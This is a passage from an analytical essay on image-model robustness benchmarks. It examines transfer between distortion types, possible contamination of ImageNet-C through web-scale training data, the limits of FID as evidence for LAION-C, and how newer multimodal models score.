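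The noises in ImageNet-C, including impulse noise (a colour version of salt-and-pepper noise), overlapped strongly. Transfer between kinds of noise is therefore possible with the milder ImageNet-C levels and a supply of clean pictures, but the experiment doesn't show which of these two conditions matters more.

The size of the effect also narrows the disagreement. Rusak and colleagues found that noise training added about 32 points on noise and about 5 on the other distortions. Some of those 5 points may come from distortions that resemble noise. Mintun and colleagues found that glass blur behaves more like noise than like blur, since it shuffles pixels at random. I think the studies together show that training on one distortion helps a lot on closely related ones, but helps only a little on average on the rest and sometimes hurts.

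Laugros and colleagues also found two simple distortions that don't overlap with any in ImageNet-C. One paints a plain border around the picture, and the other covers a random square. They tested four models known for good ImageNet-C scores, including one from Rusak and colleagues that was trained on noise designed to cause errors. On ImageNet-C's noise, blur and pixelation, that model's corruption error was 60, against 81 for an ordinary ResNet-50 (lower is better). But its error was higher than the ResNet-50's on both new distortions, at 58 against 53 on the border and 71 against 63 on the covered square. Two of the other three models were also worse than the ResNet-50 on both, while AugMix was slightly better on the border and equal on the square.

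Rankings can change between benchmarks for the same reason. Among 40 models that score at least 60% on ImageNet-C, Li and colleagues report a rank correlation (Kendall's τ) of 0.66 between ImageNet-C and LAION-C. Ignoring ties, the two benchmarks put about 83% of model pairs in the same order.

### Accidental training on the distortions

Researchers can also train a model on test distortions unintentionally. When they trained mainly on ImageNet, they could be fairly sure that it contained few foggy or noisy pictures, but web collections contain pictures of every quality. Li and colleagues argue that the training data of models trained on these collections already includes the distortions in ImageNet-C. They built a new benchmark because a good score on ImageNet-C may therefore reflect familiarity with the distortions rather than robustness.

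They give three pieces of evidence. First, they searched LAION for the names of ImageNet-C's distortions and easily found pictures that looked similar. This shows that such pictures exist, but not how many there are or whether they affect the models' scores.

Second, models do well on ImageNet-C but vary widely on LAION-C. Li and colleagues treat LAION-C's greater difficulty as a sign that it is further from the training data. But a benchmark can also be hard because its distortions remove information, so the argument is strong only for distortions with a high fine-tuned score, such as Vertical Lines.

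Third, they measured the distance between collections of pictures with the Fréchet inception distance, or FID. A CLIP-trained ViT-B converts each picture into a list of features, and FID compares the average and spread of those features in the two collections. The FID from LAION is about 70 for LAION-C and about 40 for ImageNet-C. They report no distance for undistorted ImageNet photographs, so we can't tell how much of the 40 comes from the distortions and how much from ImageNet's choice of subjects.

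A more serious weakness is that FID compares whole collections of pictures, while a model may need only a few relevant ones. Mintun and colleagues showed this by training networks on mixtures of impulse noise and motion blur, then testing them on impulse noise. As the share of impulse noise in training fell, the average training distortion moved steadily further from the test distortion, but the error stayed low until almost no impulse noise was left.

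If one in every 36,000 pictures in a collection of two billion were a photo mosaic, the collection would contain about 56,000 mosaics. That is as many as Li and colleagues would have used in fine-tuning if they divided their training pictures evenly among the six distortions. So few mosaics would hardly change the FID. A model might learn less from them because they would have captions rather than class labels, but a large FID can't rule out that it learned something. Glitched pictures are probably on the web too, since Li and colleagues based their version on a public program for making them.

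A better test would be to search the training data for the pictures nearest to each LAION-C distortion, using a measure like the minimum distance above. With enough compute, you could then remove those pictures, retrain the model and see whether its score fell. The test only works when the training data is open.

### When an untuned model comes close to the fine-tuned score

If an untuned model scores about as well as the fine-tuned one, it already extracts nearly all of the signal that fine-tuning found. That cell then no longer helps separate good models, unless a better fine-tuning run shows that there is more to gain. The comparison doesn't show whether the untuned model generalised from other pictures or had similar distortions in its training data.

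On Luminance Checkerboard, the untuned ViT-Large slightly beats the fine-tuned ViT-Huge. The ViT-Large was trained on 400 million captioned images that OpenAI collected and has not released for others to search. Because it was not trained on LAION, the FID between LAION and LAION-C is little evidence of what it had seen before. The ViT-Large averages only 22.4% on Stickers, so its success on the checkerboard does not show that it is robust to strange distortions in general.

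Testing the fine-tuned model on new distortions is the most direct way to tell the explanations apart. For the checkerboard, you could change the size of the squares, replace them with triangles or tint them instead of brightening them. If the model's accuracy dropped sharply on these variants, while models fine-tuned on each variant scored well, the original result would probably depend on familiarity with that particular pattern. If its accuracy stayed high on the variants and on unrelated new distortions, that would be good evidence of robustness.

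The best untuned model scores 35 points below the fine-tuned one on Vertical Lines, but it may be impossible to close that gap without training on the distortion. A fair target for an untuned model would be the best score from a model trained on many other distortions but not on this one. Li and colleagues do not report such a score.

### Scores from newer models

A brief search in early December 2026 found no LAION-C scores for models released in late 2025 or 2026, so it is unclear how close those models come to the fine-tuned score of 87.7%. The newest multimodal models that Li and colleagues tested, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, scored 54.1% and 50.2% on a sample of 48,000 LAION-C images. Both date from 2024, and current models may well do much better.

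It is hard to predict a model's LAION-C score from tests on other distortions. The benchmark by Saxena and colleagues covers newer open models from the Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5, Molmo2 and Gemma 3 families, and many of its distortions also appear in ImageNet-C. At the lowest severity, between 64% and 91% of the graded distortions lowered a model's MMBench score by no more than one point. But across all the settings, each model's score fell by 26 to 34 points in its worst one. Changes such as enlarging or warping the picture caused the largest drops. A model can therefore do well on most familiar distortions and still fail badly on one of them.

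The LAION-C images are public, so anyone with access to a newer model can run the test, but later training sets may also contain the images. A developer who reports a high score should therefore say whether the training data excluded the benchmark, and add results on a few distortions created after that data was collected.
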